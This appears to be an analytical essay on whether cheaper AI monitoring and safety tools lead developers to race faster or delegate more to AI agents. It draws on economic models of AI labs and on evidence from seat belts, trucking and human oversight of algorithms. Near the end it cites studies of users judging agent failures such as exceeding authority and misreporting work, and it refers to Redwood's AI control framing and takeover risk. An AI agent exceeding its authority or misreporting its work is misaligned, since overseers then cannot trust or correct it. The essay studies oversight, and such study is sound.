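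As an invented example, suppose each step raises a firm's profit by about 10 percent, while the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point per step. The frontier then stops after ten steps, with a 39 percent cumulative chance of disaster. If a tool halves the hazard at every level, the frontier goes to twenty steps and the chance of disaster rises to 63 percent. The increase depends on profits continuing to grow at the same rate. If the gains ran out after twelve steps, the tool would reduce the chance of disaster from 39 to 30 percent.

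The limit also depends on whether firms can see each other stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A monitor that watches agents inside one company doesn't help with this, because it doesn't show rivals whether the company has slowed down.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is no longer permanent and safety advances at its own steady rate. Disaster can occur only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. The firms can race, or pace themselves so that capability and safety advance together. A higher risk of disaster and faster progress in safety both favour pacing.

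In the simplest case the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Two firms that start level with safety then do better by pacing than by racing if:

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year and safety moves at half the top speed. Pacing is then better for both firms if the hazard is at least 5 percent a year. A monitor that cuts the hazard from 6 to 4 percent makes them both prefer to race. If they had been pacing and switched to racing, the chance of disaster over ten years would rise from zero to 33 percent. But if the monitor also helps researchers learn, and safety progress rises to 70 percent of the top speed, the threshold falls to 3 percent, so pacing remains better.

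Firms may race even if they prefer to pace. Over a middle range of hazards, the model has one equilibrium in which firms pace and another in which they race, and even very fast safety progress doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium. Pacing is also harder to sustain if a firm can build up capabilities in secret before deploying them.

Safety progress is useful in this model because the firms are assumed to be able to wait for it and to want to survive to enjoy the profits. This partly fits AI companies, since a catastrophe would end their profits too. But the model's steady, visible safety threshold is an idealisation. A real company can't observe how far ahead of safety it is, and it does some of the safety research that would move the threshold.

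In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how strong the incentive to race could be. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each extra month of accumulated safety knowledge cuts future hazard by about 8 percent. Waiting also adds a month of exposure to the current systems, so delay is worthwhile only if the reduction in future hazard outweighs that exposure.

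In the main scenario, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, they would take 69 months with a 4.1 percent chance. At the racing speed, a month's delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083, yet no laboratory slows down. Impatience and others' share of the harm account for only 0.0075 of that 0.083, and the contest for commercial leadership accounts for the rest.

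In this model, raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, a small reduction compared with the effect of the common rule. Gan draws the same lesson for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. Gan argues that the audits could lower risk, but the companies would still gain as much from going faster.

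These figures describe a scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The contest is easy to recognise in today's industry, but how much of the companies' speed it explains is more an assumption of the model than a finding.

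### When a safety rule lets someone else relax

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model crowding out in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The creator invests in safety first, the specialist adds more, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

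Their equations are simple enough to work through with invented numbers. Suppose each firm receives 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. This example keeps the revenue split fixed, although the firms bargain over it in the full model.

| | No rules | Specialist's product must reach 0.8 | Creator must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 |
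|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by creator | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Safety added by specialist | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Final safety | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Creator's payoff | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

With no rules, each firm adds 0.5 to the product's safety, for a total of 1.0. A rule that the specialist must reach 0.8 lowers the total to 0.8, because the creator can then do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach that level alone. Doing nothing saves the creator 0.25 in costs and loses it 0.20 in revenue, so the creator gains 0.05, while the specialist loses 0.59.

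Rules for both firms work as a commitment. Each firm wants the other to do more for safety and would do a little more in return, but neither can trust the other to follow through. Once the law binds both, safety rises and both firms earn more. Laufer and colleagues show that the backfiring is common in their model. It occurs whenever, without the rule, the creator would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit.

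Making safety cheaper has a different effect from requiring it. If a new tool halves the specialist's cost of adding safety, the specialist adds 1.0, the creator still adds 0.5, and the final product reaches 1.5. The specialist's contribution doesn't crowd out the creator's, because each unit of safety the creator adds still earns it the same revenue. Under the weak rule, the creator could do less because the specialist was guaranteed to make up any shortfall. A monitoring tool could provide a similar guarantee if every business customer had to run it, and a model developer might then put less work into making the model itself safe.

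This reasoning assumes that customers pay for safety and that the creator can count on a downstream business to supply it. The AI industry does have model developers and separate businesses that build on their models. But some developers also make the final product, as Anthropic does with its coding agent, and can't leave safety to anyone else. Customers will also pay more readily for an agent that doesn't delete their files than for one that is less likely to harm strangers. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that firms have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For those harms, an unregulated creator may add little safety to begin with, so a weak rule couldn't reduce it much.

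### A developer that would rather be safe

The developers discussed so far want something different from what bystanders want. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy, starts from a developer with good intentions. This "rushed reasonable developer" shares the preferences and beliefs of people worried about AI risk, but stopping would be too risky. For instance, a less careful competitor might be a year behind, and it might be disastrous if that competitor caught up.

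This developer gives up some usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. Better safety techniques let it get more safety from the same sacrifice. If it is willing to lose 20 percent of its speed, a monitor that slows it down less lets it add more protection within that 20 percent. Redwood distinguishes this from raising the safety budget, which means persuading the developer to sacrifice more.

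A reasonable developer might still use part of the safety gain to move faster, and its own systems might even become more dangerous as a result. Suppose it runs a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe itself, and there is a 20 percent risk that a reckless rival overtakes it and causes one. With a better monitor, the developer speeds up until its own risk is 12 percent, but the rival is now less likely to overtake it, so the risk from the rival falls to 10 percent. The total risk drops from 30 to 22 percent, even though the monitor would seem to have backfired if we counted only the developer's own accidents. The speed example has no such rival, so extra speed there can only increase the danger to bystanders.

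The argument's weakness is that every developer can believe it is the careful one. If two rivals each speed up to keep the other from winning, the risk from both goes up, even if both are sincere.

The effect of cheaper safety also depends on whether a developer fixes how much speed it gives up or how much risk it accepts. A developer that always gives up 20 percent of its speed will lower its risk if it gets a monitor that slows it less. One that aims to keep risk just under some acceptable level will use the whole gain to go faster. The second seems closer to how a company behaves when it sets a risk threshold and releases whatever falls below it. A legal limit on risk would have the same effect once companies reached it, letting them use better monitors to go faster without making anyone safer.

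Redwood does not claim that its model fits every company. It also considers developers with limited political will, who care less about the risks but make concessions to people who care more, such as employees who might quit. If those people can choose the concessions, they will pick the measures that do the most good for their cost, so making safety cheaper still leads to more of it. The model fails when the pressure comes from people who judge safety differently, including regulators, poorly informed staff and the public. The developer will then buy whatever satisfies them, which could be a cheap monitor that produces reassuring reports rather than a more expensive one that catches more.

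Redwood expects both kinds of situation. It also expects companies to run roughly a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover each year, a level it thinks regulators would find insane. If that is right, fully reasonable developers will be rare. Small groups of safety staff inside the companies are a better fit, because they have limited influence and good reason to spend it on the measures that give the most protection for their cost. A cheaper monitor is clearly good for them, as long as nobody else at the company treats it as permission to go faster.

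## When safety or supervision became cheaper in driving, trucking and management

In a model, whether cheaper safety backfires depends on how strongly the modeler assumes people respond to it. Road safety researchers have been trying to measure that response since the 1970s. They compare the protection a device should give, based on laboratory or track tests, with what happens to crashes and deaths on real roads. The offset is the part of the expected benefit that drivers cancel out by changing how they drive, for example by going faster, and a full offset leaves no safety gain.

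Estimates cover this entire range, though most of the findings of a full offset are shakier than they first look.

### Safety rules for American cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and several other safety features. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman found in a 1975 study that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding he was most confident about, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman argued that extra deaths among people outside cars had cancelled the benefit to those inside.

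Peltzman used national trends in traffic deaths, along with economic and other variables, to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. Any error in that estimate carries over into the offset. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed out that other researchers had found that seat belts and the federal design standards greatly reduced deaths among car occupants.

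Later studies of the same question reached different results. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but much less than the engineering benefit. *Buckle up or slow down* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found an offset large enough to matter but could not estimate it precisely. National trends probably can't settle the size of the offset, because so much else about cars, roads and drivers was changing at the same time.

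### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, starting with New York in December 1984, so researchers can compare states with and without one. Cohen and Einav made this comparison in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, using data on belt use and deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a car's seat belts can't protect. If belts make drivers careless, these deaths should rise as belt use rises.

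In the simplest comparison, states where more people wore seat belts had more deaths among people outside cars, but also more among people inside them, which can't be an effect of the belts. The likely reason is that people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore controlled for lasting differences between states and used only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. They found that deaths inside cars fell by about 1.3 percent for each 10 percent rise in belt use, with no significant effect on deaths outside cars.

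Comparisons between companies that monitor their AI agents and companies that don't will have the same problem, because the companies with the riskiest agents have the most reason to monitor them.

The finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out a small one. For each 10 percent rise in belt use, the reported uncertainty allows for anything from a 2.8 percent fall to a 2 percent rise in deaths outside cars. But about seven times as many people died inside cars as outside them, so even a 2 percent rise would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved. This is good evidence against a full offset. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2023 reassessment by Anderson and colleagues as successful. They found that laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent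 fewer deaths inside cars.

Belts still saved fewer lives than the government expected. It estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. This shortfall doesn't show that drivers became careless. When Cohen and Einav checked the number of accidents in 17 states, they again found no significant effect of belt use.

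Their main results are for deaths per mile driven, so they don't show whether people drove more. That probably matters little for seat belts, since few people take a trip because they have a belt. It matters much more for AI agents, where the main worry is how much work people hand over.

### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them, which makes this the cleanest road test of whether drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe the trial in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They based their hypothesis on risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their driving to keep their risk at a fixed level. If so, better brakes should not make driving safer in the long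 run, because they don't change how much risk drivers will accept.

Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* reports that the two groups of taxis had similar crash rates overall. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

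But the groups had different kinds of crashes. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm even though they did not reduce the number of crashes.

The opposite can happen too. Evans cites an analysis of Canadian insurance data in which cars with anti-lock brakes had 9 percent fewer claims, but the average claim was 10 percent more severe. Together, these figures imply almost no change in the total. An evaluation of a tool for AI agents that counted incidents without weighing their severity could make the tool look better or worse than it is.

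Harm can also shift from one kind of crash to another without anyone driving less carefully, because a car that stops faster gives the driver behind less time to react. Evans, who worked at General Motors, compared seven of its models that lacked anti-lock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. On wet roads, the cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32 percent less likely to run into the car in front but about 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind.

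A safety device might also fall short because drivers are unable to use it well. A survey by TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggested that many drivers could not benefit from the brakes even when they understood them, perhaps because they lacked the strength. These drivers would need a better design or different training, as telling them to be more careful would do little good.

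Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched their answers to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

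The data give only weak support for that conclusion. They don't include driving speeds, and only 16 of the accidents in the sample involved an evident injury or worse. The best estimate is that airbags cut the chance of such an injury by 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percent, so the true effect could easily have been a large benefit or a small harm.

The benchmark is also uncertain. The paper gives the government's engineering forecast for airbags as 20 percent fewer injuries and up to 40 percent fewer deaths in one place, and as up to 40 percent fewer evident injuries in another. Its estimate shows no offset against the first forecast and an offset of about half against the second.

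### Who takes more risk

In the cost and game models, careful people seemed the most likely to expand what they do when safety becomes easier to achieve, because fear of harm had been holding them back. Winston and colleagues reach a similar view. In their data, safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and anti-lock brakes. The researchers argue that these drivers were already about as safe as they wanted to be, so they used the extra protection to drive faster.

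Police records from Israel suggest otherwise. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* used a year of national data and found more speeding tickets among cars with safety systems, but only among those that also had parking tickets, a sign that the driver tends to break rules. The records show actual behaviour, which Winston and colleagues could only infer, but they can't show that the safety systems caused the speeding, because people who like to drive fast may also buy better-equipped cars.

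*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that as Formula One cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, drivers raced more recklessly, which fully offset the safety gains and left the estimated number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers gain far more from speed than commuters do, and fear of death must have been one of the main things holding them back in those years. They resemble the competing developers in the game models more than ordinary motorists do, but one sport over one decade is too little evidence for a general rule.

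*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies that used surveys, crash data or experiments. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, helmet use was associated with safer cycling.

This count weights weak and strong studies equally, and careful cyclists may be more likely to wear helmets. The review also isn't fully independent of Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), because the two papers share authors. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, the 2018 paper, criticised a "false conclusion" in this literature. Still, if people generally cancelled out every safety gain, the effect should have been easier to find.

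Whether people chose the protection may explain some of the difference. Seat belt laws apply to people who would not have chosen to wear belts and may have no plans to drive faster. A driver who pays extra for anti-lock brakes may be buying them to drive faster in the rain, and Winston and colleagues' model allows for this. If so, people who choose a safety tool will compensate more than people who are required to use it. A company that buys a monitor so that it can run more agents is more like the driver who buys anti-lock brakes.

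Drivers also respond to rewards for avoiding accidents. Gerald Wilde, the psychologist behind risk homeostasis, describes a German scheme that paid truck and van drivers 350 marks for each half-year without an at-fault accident. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their earlier level in the first year and stayed there for over three decades. In California, drivers who earned an extra year on their licence for each accident-free year had 22 percent fewer accidents in the scheme's first year. Such rewards can tempt people not to report accidents, though Wilde notes that researchers have found this only for minor ones. The German result is still much larger than anything anti-lock brakes achieved, and it came from changing drivers' motivation rather than their vehicles.

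### A safety course that put more people on the road

A trial of driver education in DeKalb County, Georgia, shows how an increase in driving can cancel a gain in safety. Researchers randomly assigned more than 16,000 secondary school students to an advanced course of about 70 hours, a basic course of 20 hours, or no course from the programme (de Winter and Kovácsová, 2016, *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement*). The advanced course was the best that driving educators could design, with classroom teaching, practice on a closed range and training on real roads.

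| | No course | Advanced course |
|---|---|---|
| Students licensed within six months | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| Crashes per 100 licensed drivers in first six months | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Miles driven on the day before a survey | 24.9 | 21.1 |

Licensed drivers who had finished the advanced course had about 16 percent fewer crashes each. In the cost models' terms, the break-even volume is 12.2 ÷ 10.2, or about 1.2, so a 20 percent increase in drivers would cancel the gain. The share of students with licences rose by almost exactly 20 percent. Multiplying crashes per licensed driver by the share of students with licences gives about 7.2 crashes per 100 students in both groups. This calculation is rough because the crash figure leaves out students who dropped out of the course, but the original researchers also found no significant difference in crashes per assigned student.

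A later reanalysis that controlled for students' grades and family background was less favourable. It found that students assigned to the advanced course were 16 percent more likely to get a licence and 11 percent more likely to have crashed.

The course may not have made driving safer, either. Its graduates drove fewer miles, and crashes per surveyed mile were almost the same for both groups. Graduates also had better grades on average, which suggests that more conscientious students were more likely to finish. If so, the crash rate per driver made the course look protective when its main effect was to get teenagers licensed sooner.

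It is debatable whether that counts as a failure, since the students wanted to be able to drive. de Winter and Kovácsová note that experts still disagree about whether to judge the course by its effect on each licensed driver or on everyone assigned to it. Similarly, a company can report the harm its AI agents do per action, but the public is exposed to the total harm, which also depends on how many actions the agents take.

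The DeKalb course made it easier to start driving, much as an automated check makes it easier to leave an agent running. That could increase driving without making anyone reckless. For AI agents, this kind of growth in use may well matter more than the effect researchers have looked for with seat belts, in which people take more risks because they feel protected.

### Computers that watched truck drivers

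Trucking is a closer parallel, because the new tools there made supervision itself cheaper. Trucking companies used to know little about how a driver treated a truck on the road. If the company owned the truck, it paid for the wear from fast or careless driving. One solution was for the driver to own the truck and pay for the wear himself. That gave him a reason to look after it, but it also gave him more bargaining power, because the company no longer controlled the truck.

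On-board computers, which spread through American trucking in the 1980s and 1990s, could record how a driver drove. Baker and Hubbard (2000), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that driver ownership fell where trucks got these computers, especially on long hauls and hauls that needed specialised trailers. Drivers who did not own their trucks also drove better with the computers. In the later version of the paper, Baker and Hubbard explain that owning the truck gives drivers an incentive to drive well but can lead to costly bargaining over the truck. Once a company could check the driving, it had less need for drivers to own their trucks.

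These findings partly support premise 2. Companies put employees in charge of company trucks on long trips, which had been hard to justify when nobody could see how they drove. The companies also gained control, because they owned more of the trucks and could see more of what happened to them, while independent drivers lost some control. In this case, contrary to premise 3, cheaper supervision increased both delegation and control.

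The effect also depended on what the computers did. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) examined whether businesses with goods to ship used their own trucks or hired an outside carrier. It used the spread of different types of on-board computer between 1987 and 1997 to separate two kinds of feature. Some improved drivers' incentives by showing how they drove, while others improved the allocation of trucks, for example by helping a dispatcher send the nearest one to the next load.

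Baker and Hubbard found that the incentive features led shippers to carry more goods themselves, while the allocation features led them to hand more of the work to outside carriers. A shipper that can supervise its own drivers has less reason to hire someone else's. Better allocation is more useful to a carrier with many customers, which can fill a truck on its return trip with another customer's goods. Because the two effects were opposite and the same onboard computer could have both kinds of feature, a study that recorded only whether a truck had a computer could have found almost no effect.

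These were observational studies, and companies chose which trucks to equip. A company that already planned to take over its long-haul routes might have bought computers for that reason. The differences between types of haul and types of feature make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

### Cheap information and cheap communication

In 2014, Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen argued that tools that make information easier to get shift a firm's decisions to the people doing the work, while tools that make communication easier shift them to managers.

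For example, suppose each worker in a factory brings ten problems a day to a manager who has time to settle forty. She can supervise four workers. If the firm gives the workers a database that answers half their questions, each brings her only five problems a day. She can then supervise eight workers, but she settles half as many problems for each.

Suppose instead that the firm gives everyone a messaging system that halves the time workers spend asking their manager a question and the time she spends answering it. Workers now ask about things they used to decide for themselves, and each sends her twenty questions a day. She can answer eighty, so she still supervises four people but makes twice as many of the decisions in each person's work.

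Both tools make the manager more productive, and a firm might describe both as cheaper supervision. The database lets the firm grow with the same number of managers, while the messaging system gives each manager more say. A manager with fast messaging could still take on more workers and answer each of them less carefully, but each tool makes one choice easier than the other, as the two kinds of feature did in trucking. Whether cheaper supervision increases or reduces control therefore depends partly on the tool.

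### Where the parallel breaks down

A seat belt makes driving safer but not quicker or cheaper, whereas an automated check also saves time spent on approvals. That saving would give a company a reason to run more agents even if the added safety didn't affect its decision. Most of the road evidence therefore tests only part of premise 2, and the low offsets for belts and helmets are weak evidence of how people respond to saving time.

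AI agent use also has much more room to grow. A person can drive only one car at a time, for a limited number of hours a day, while a company can start another thousand copies of an agent if it can afford the computing power. In DeKalb, a 20 percent rise in drivers was enough to cancel the measured gain. It might take a far larger rise in agent use to cancel the gain from a good automated check, but agent use can also grow far more than driving.

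Drivers bear much of their own risk, whereas a company that trusts its monitor too much may pass most of the harm to customers or strangers. As in the cost and game models, such a company has less caution to lose when its agents become safer, but also less reason to stop expanding. The German bonus scheme suggests that changing who pays for accidents can reduce them more than improving the equipment does, though it dealt with accidents that could be seen and attributed to a driver.

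Police record most serious crashes, and the US government keeps a database of every fatal one, so economists could argue for decades about effects of a few percent. Much of what can go wrong with AI agents leaves no such record. A flawed change to a training program may look like an ordinary bad result months later, and nobody counts the decisions that people could have changed but never noticed.

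The computers in trucks recorded speeds and locations, and somebody at the company decided what to do about a bad driver. An automated check can make that decision itself, so its owner may see neither the action nor the check's judgement of it. When a truck's computer missed careless driving, the company could still find the damage when its own truck came back.

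## Studies of people supervising algorithms and AI agents

Drivers and trucking companies had real control over their vehicles, so the road evidence can't show what happens when people only feel in control. The difference matters more for software because, if feeling in control is enough to make people delegate more, a tool could increase delegation without giving anyone more power to correct mistakes.

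### A small amount of control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' results on a standardised maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and more accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

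The first experiment had 288 participants in a university laboratory. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose to use it. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent did. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 816 people online to four groups. Three of the groups could change the forecasts, each up to a different limit.

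| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | n/a |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

Being able to change forecasts by 2 percentiles gives someone very little control over a model that is off by 17.5 on average. Even moving every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would only cut the average error to 15.5. Any average error between 15 and 20 percentiles earned 20 cents, so the change would typically have earned nothing extra. A person who could move forecasts by 10 percentiles had much more to gain, yet that option was barely more popular. People seem to have wanted some say in the result without caring much how large it was. They also left a third to a half of the permitted adjustment unused.

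In a third experiment with 818 people, some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for the first ten students, while others could adjust them. Everyone then chose a method for ten more students. Of those who had been able to adjust forecasts, 30 percent chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12 percent of the others. Having some control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. But part of the difference may have arisen because the people who couldn't adjust forecasts had made none themselves, and so hadn't learned how inaccurate their own forecasts were.

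These results support premise 2, but the extra delegation did no harm. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, while those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. Dietvorst and colleagues recommend adjustable forecasts to managers who want employees and customers to use algorithms more. The same method could persuade people to use a bad algorithm, though the researchers caution that it might not work for one much less accurate than the one they tested. Their participants also knew the model's average error, which users of AI agents rarely know.

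People say they want a similar arrangement with agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that participants distinguished between how much work an AI should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions. It suggests letting users delegate the work but set points where the agent must ask for approval. The forecasting experiments suggest that users might be satisfied with these approval points even if they could change very little there.

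### Oversight as a condition for using an algorithm

Governments may also accept an algorithm because somebody appears to be in control of it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies, including laws, proposed laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that these policies rely on people to correct algorithms in ways that people mostly can't.

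In the studies Green cites, people both followed algorithms when they shouldn't have and overrode them when they shouldn't have. London police accepted three times as many facial recognition matches as were correct. American judges often overrode risk assessment algorithms, but usually to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how an algorithm works didn't reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong recommendations more. There are exceptions, such as an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

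Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it raises the concern that led the court to require discretion.

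Oversight can also help the people who chose an algorithm avoid blame for its errors. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed a "horrible investigation". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. If the person who was supposed to catch the error takes the blame, the leaders who adopted the system have less reason to restrict it.

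The Loomis case is good evidence that human oversight can serve as a condition for delegation. It doesn't show how often oversight rules lead governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject, which Green did not measure. Without a human reviewer to point to, an agency might have dropped its algorithm or used it with no reviewer at all. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show evidence that people can oversee it and then get public approval.

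### Paying attention and judging well

Someone with real authority over a system still has to notice when it fails. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely than one should and missing failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure this tendency, summarises earlier research finding that people tend to be more complacent with highly reliable systems. In one earlier experiment, participants caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

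The problem is worst when failures are extremely rare. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use, and operators tend to trust these systems too much. An operator working 2,000 hours a year would see one failure every 5,000 years on average. AI agents fail far more often than that, but an automated check that removes most failures before reviewers see them makes it harder for reviewers to stay alert for the rest. Bastani and Cachon's model, discussed earlier, implies that keeping reviewers attentive would then also cost more.

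Some evidence doesn't fit this account. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested 16 volunteers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and found no link between the reliability of the automation and how much their minds wandered. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Understanding Is Key* observed rail signallers at work and found that those who intervened less understood the automation better and had more faith in it. They may have been complacent, or may have known when it was safe to leave the system alone. Records showing that people rarely interrupt an AI agent are ambiguous for the same reason.

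Even people who check AI output carefully may be unable to tell good from bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, the kind a confidence-based filter would send to a person. People who saw the AI's suggestions adopted them 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 29 percent of the time, so the questions were hard for people too. This weakens the case for automating what an AI is confident about and leaving the rest to people, at least if they see the AI's answer first. People who worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer did not show the same overreliance.

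Some tools may make people more careful. *Safety Nudges* (2026) gave chatbot users live warnings about risks in the responses they received. After the study, 26 participants said that without the warnings they verified responses more than they had before it, 17 said about the same amount and 2 said less. These are self-reports, and 20 participants also said they had continued to use chatbots largely as usual. Still, the warnings don't seem to have made people less careful. This may be because a warning leaves the user to deal with the problem, whereas an automated check that blocks an action deals with it for them.

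### Shortcuts and fading skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when she most needs to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues have stronger evidence for shortcuts than for fading skill. In one study they cite, experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. They also assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automated tests of parts of a program). In other studies, chatbot users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts are practical. But an agent can depart from its plan, and unit tests catch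 only the errors they were written to find.

The evidence cited for fading skill comes from research on people who use AI or other automation for long periods, including initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those writers weren't supervising agents, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. To measure that loss, researchers would need to test the same supervisors over months or years, ideally without their agents. Supervising agents may plausibly weaken the skill it requires, but that claim is largely an inference from other kinds of work.

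Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback, so people who have become worse at judging an agent's work could pass their mistakes on to later models. They propose adding deliberate points of friction to the software, rotating people out of oversight work and protecting time for them to practise their own skills. These measures would take up some of the time that oversight tools save.

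In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 73 experienced users judged 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done, and considered the more severe failures harder to notice. If they are right, a person watching an agent will be least useful when the stakes are highest. The study measured opinions and did not test which failures people would catch.

Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did users who had not. This might mean that experience teaches people what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so the best-hidden ones may be missing from their reports.

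### Catching mistakes in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report on fieldwork they did for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. They observed a team of biologists and computer scientists testing whether AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary laboratory analysis using acceptable scientific methods. The team set tasks, ran the agents and then examined the agents' outputs and the records of their actions. Passi also co-wrote the position paper on agents and human oversight, so the two works aren't independent.

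Passi and Singh break effective oversight into four components:

- knowledge of what an agent can do and how it tends to fail;
- observation of its actions and intermediate steps as well as its results;
- control over how it works, including its tools and data;
- intervention in time to correct a failure.

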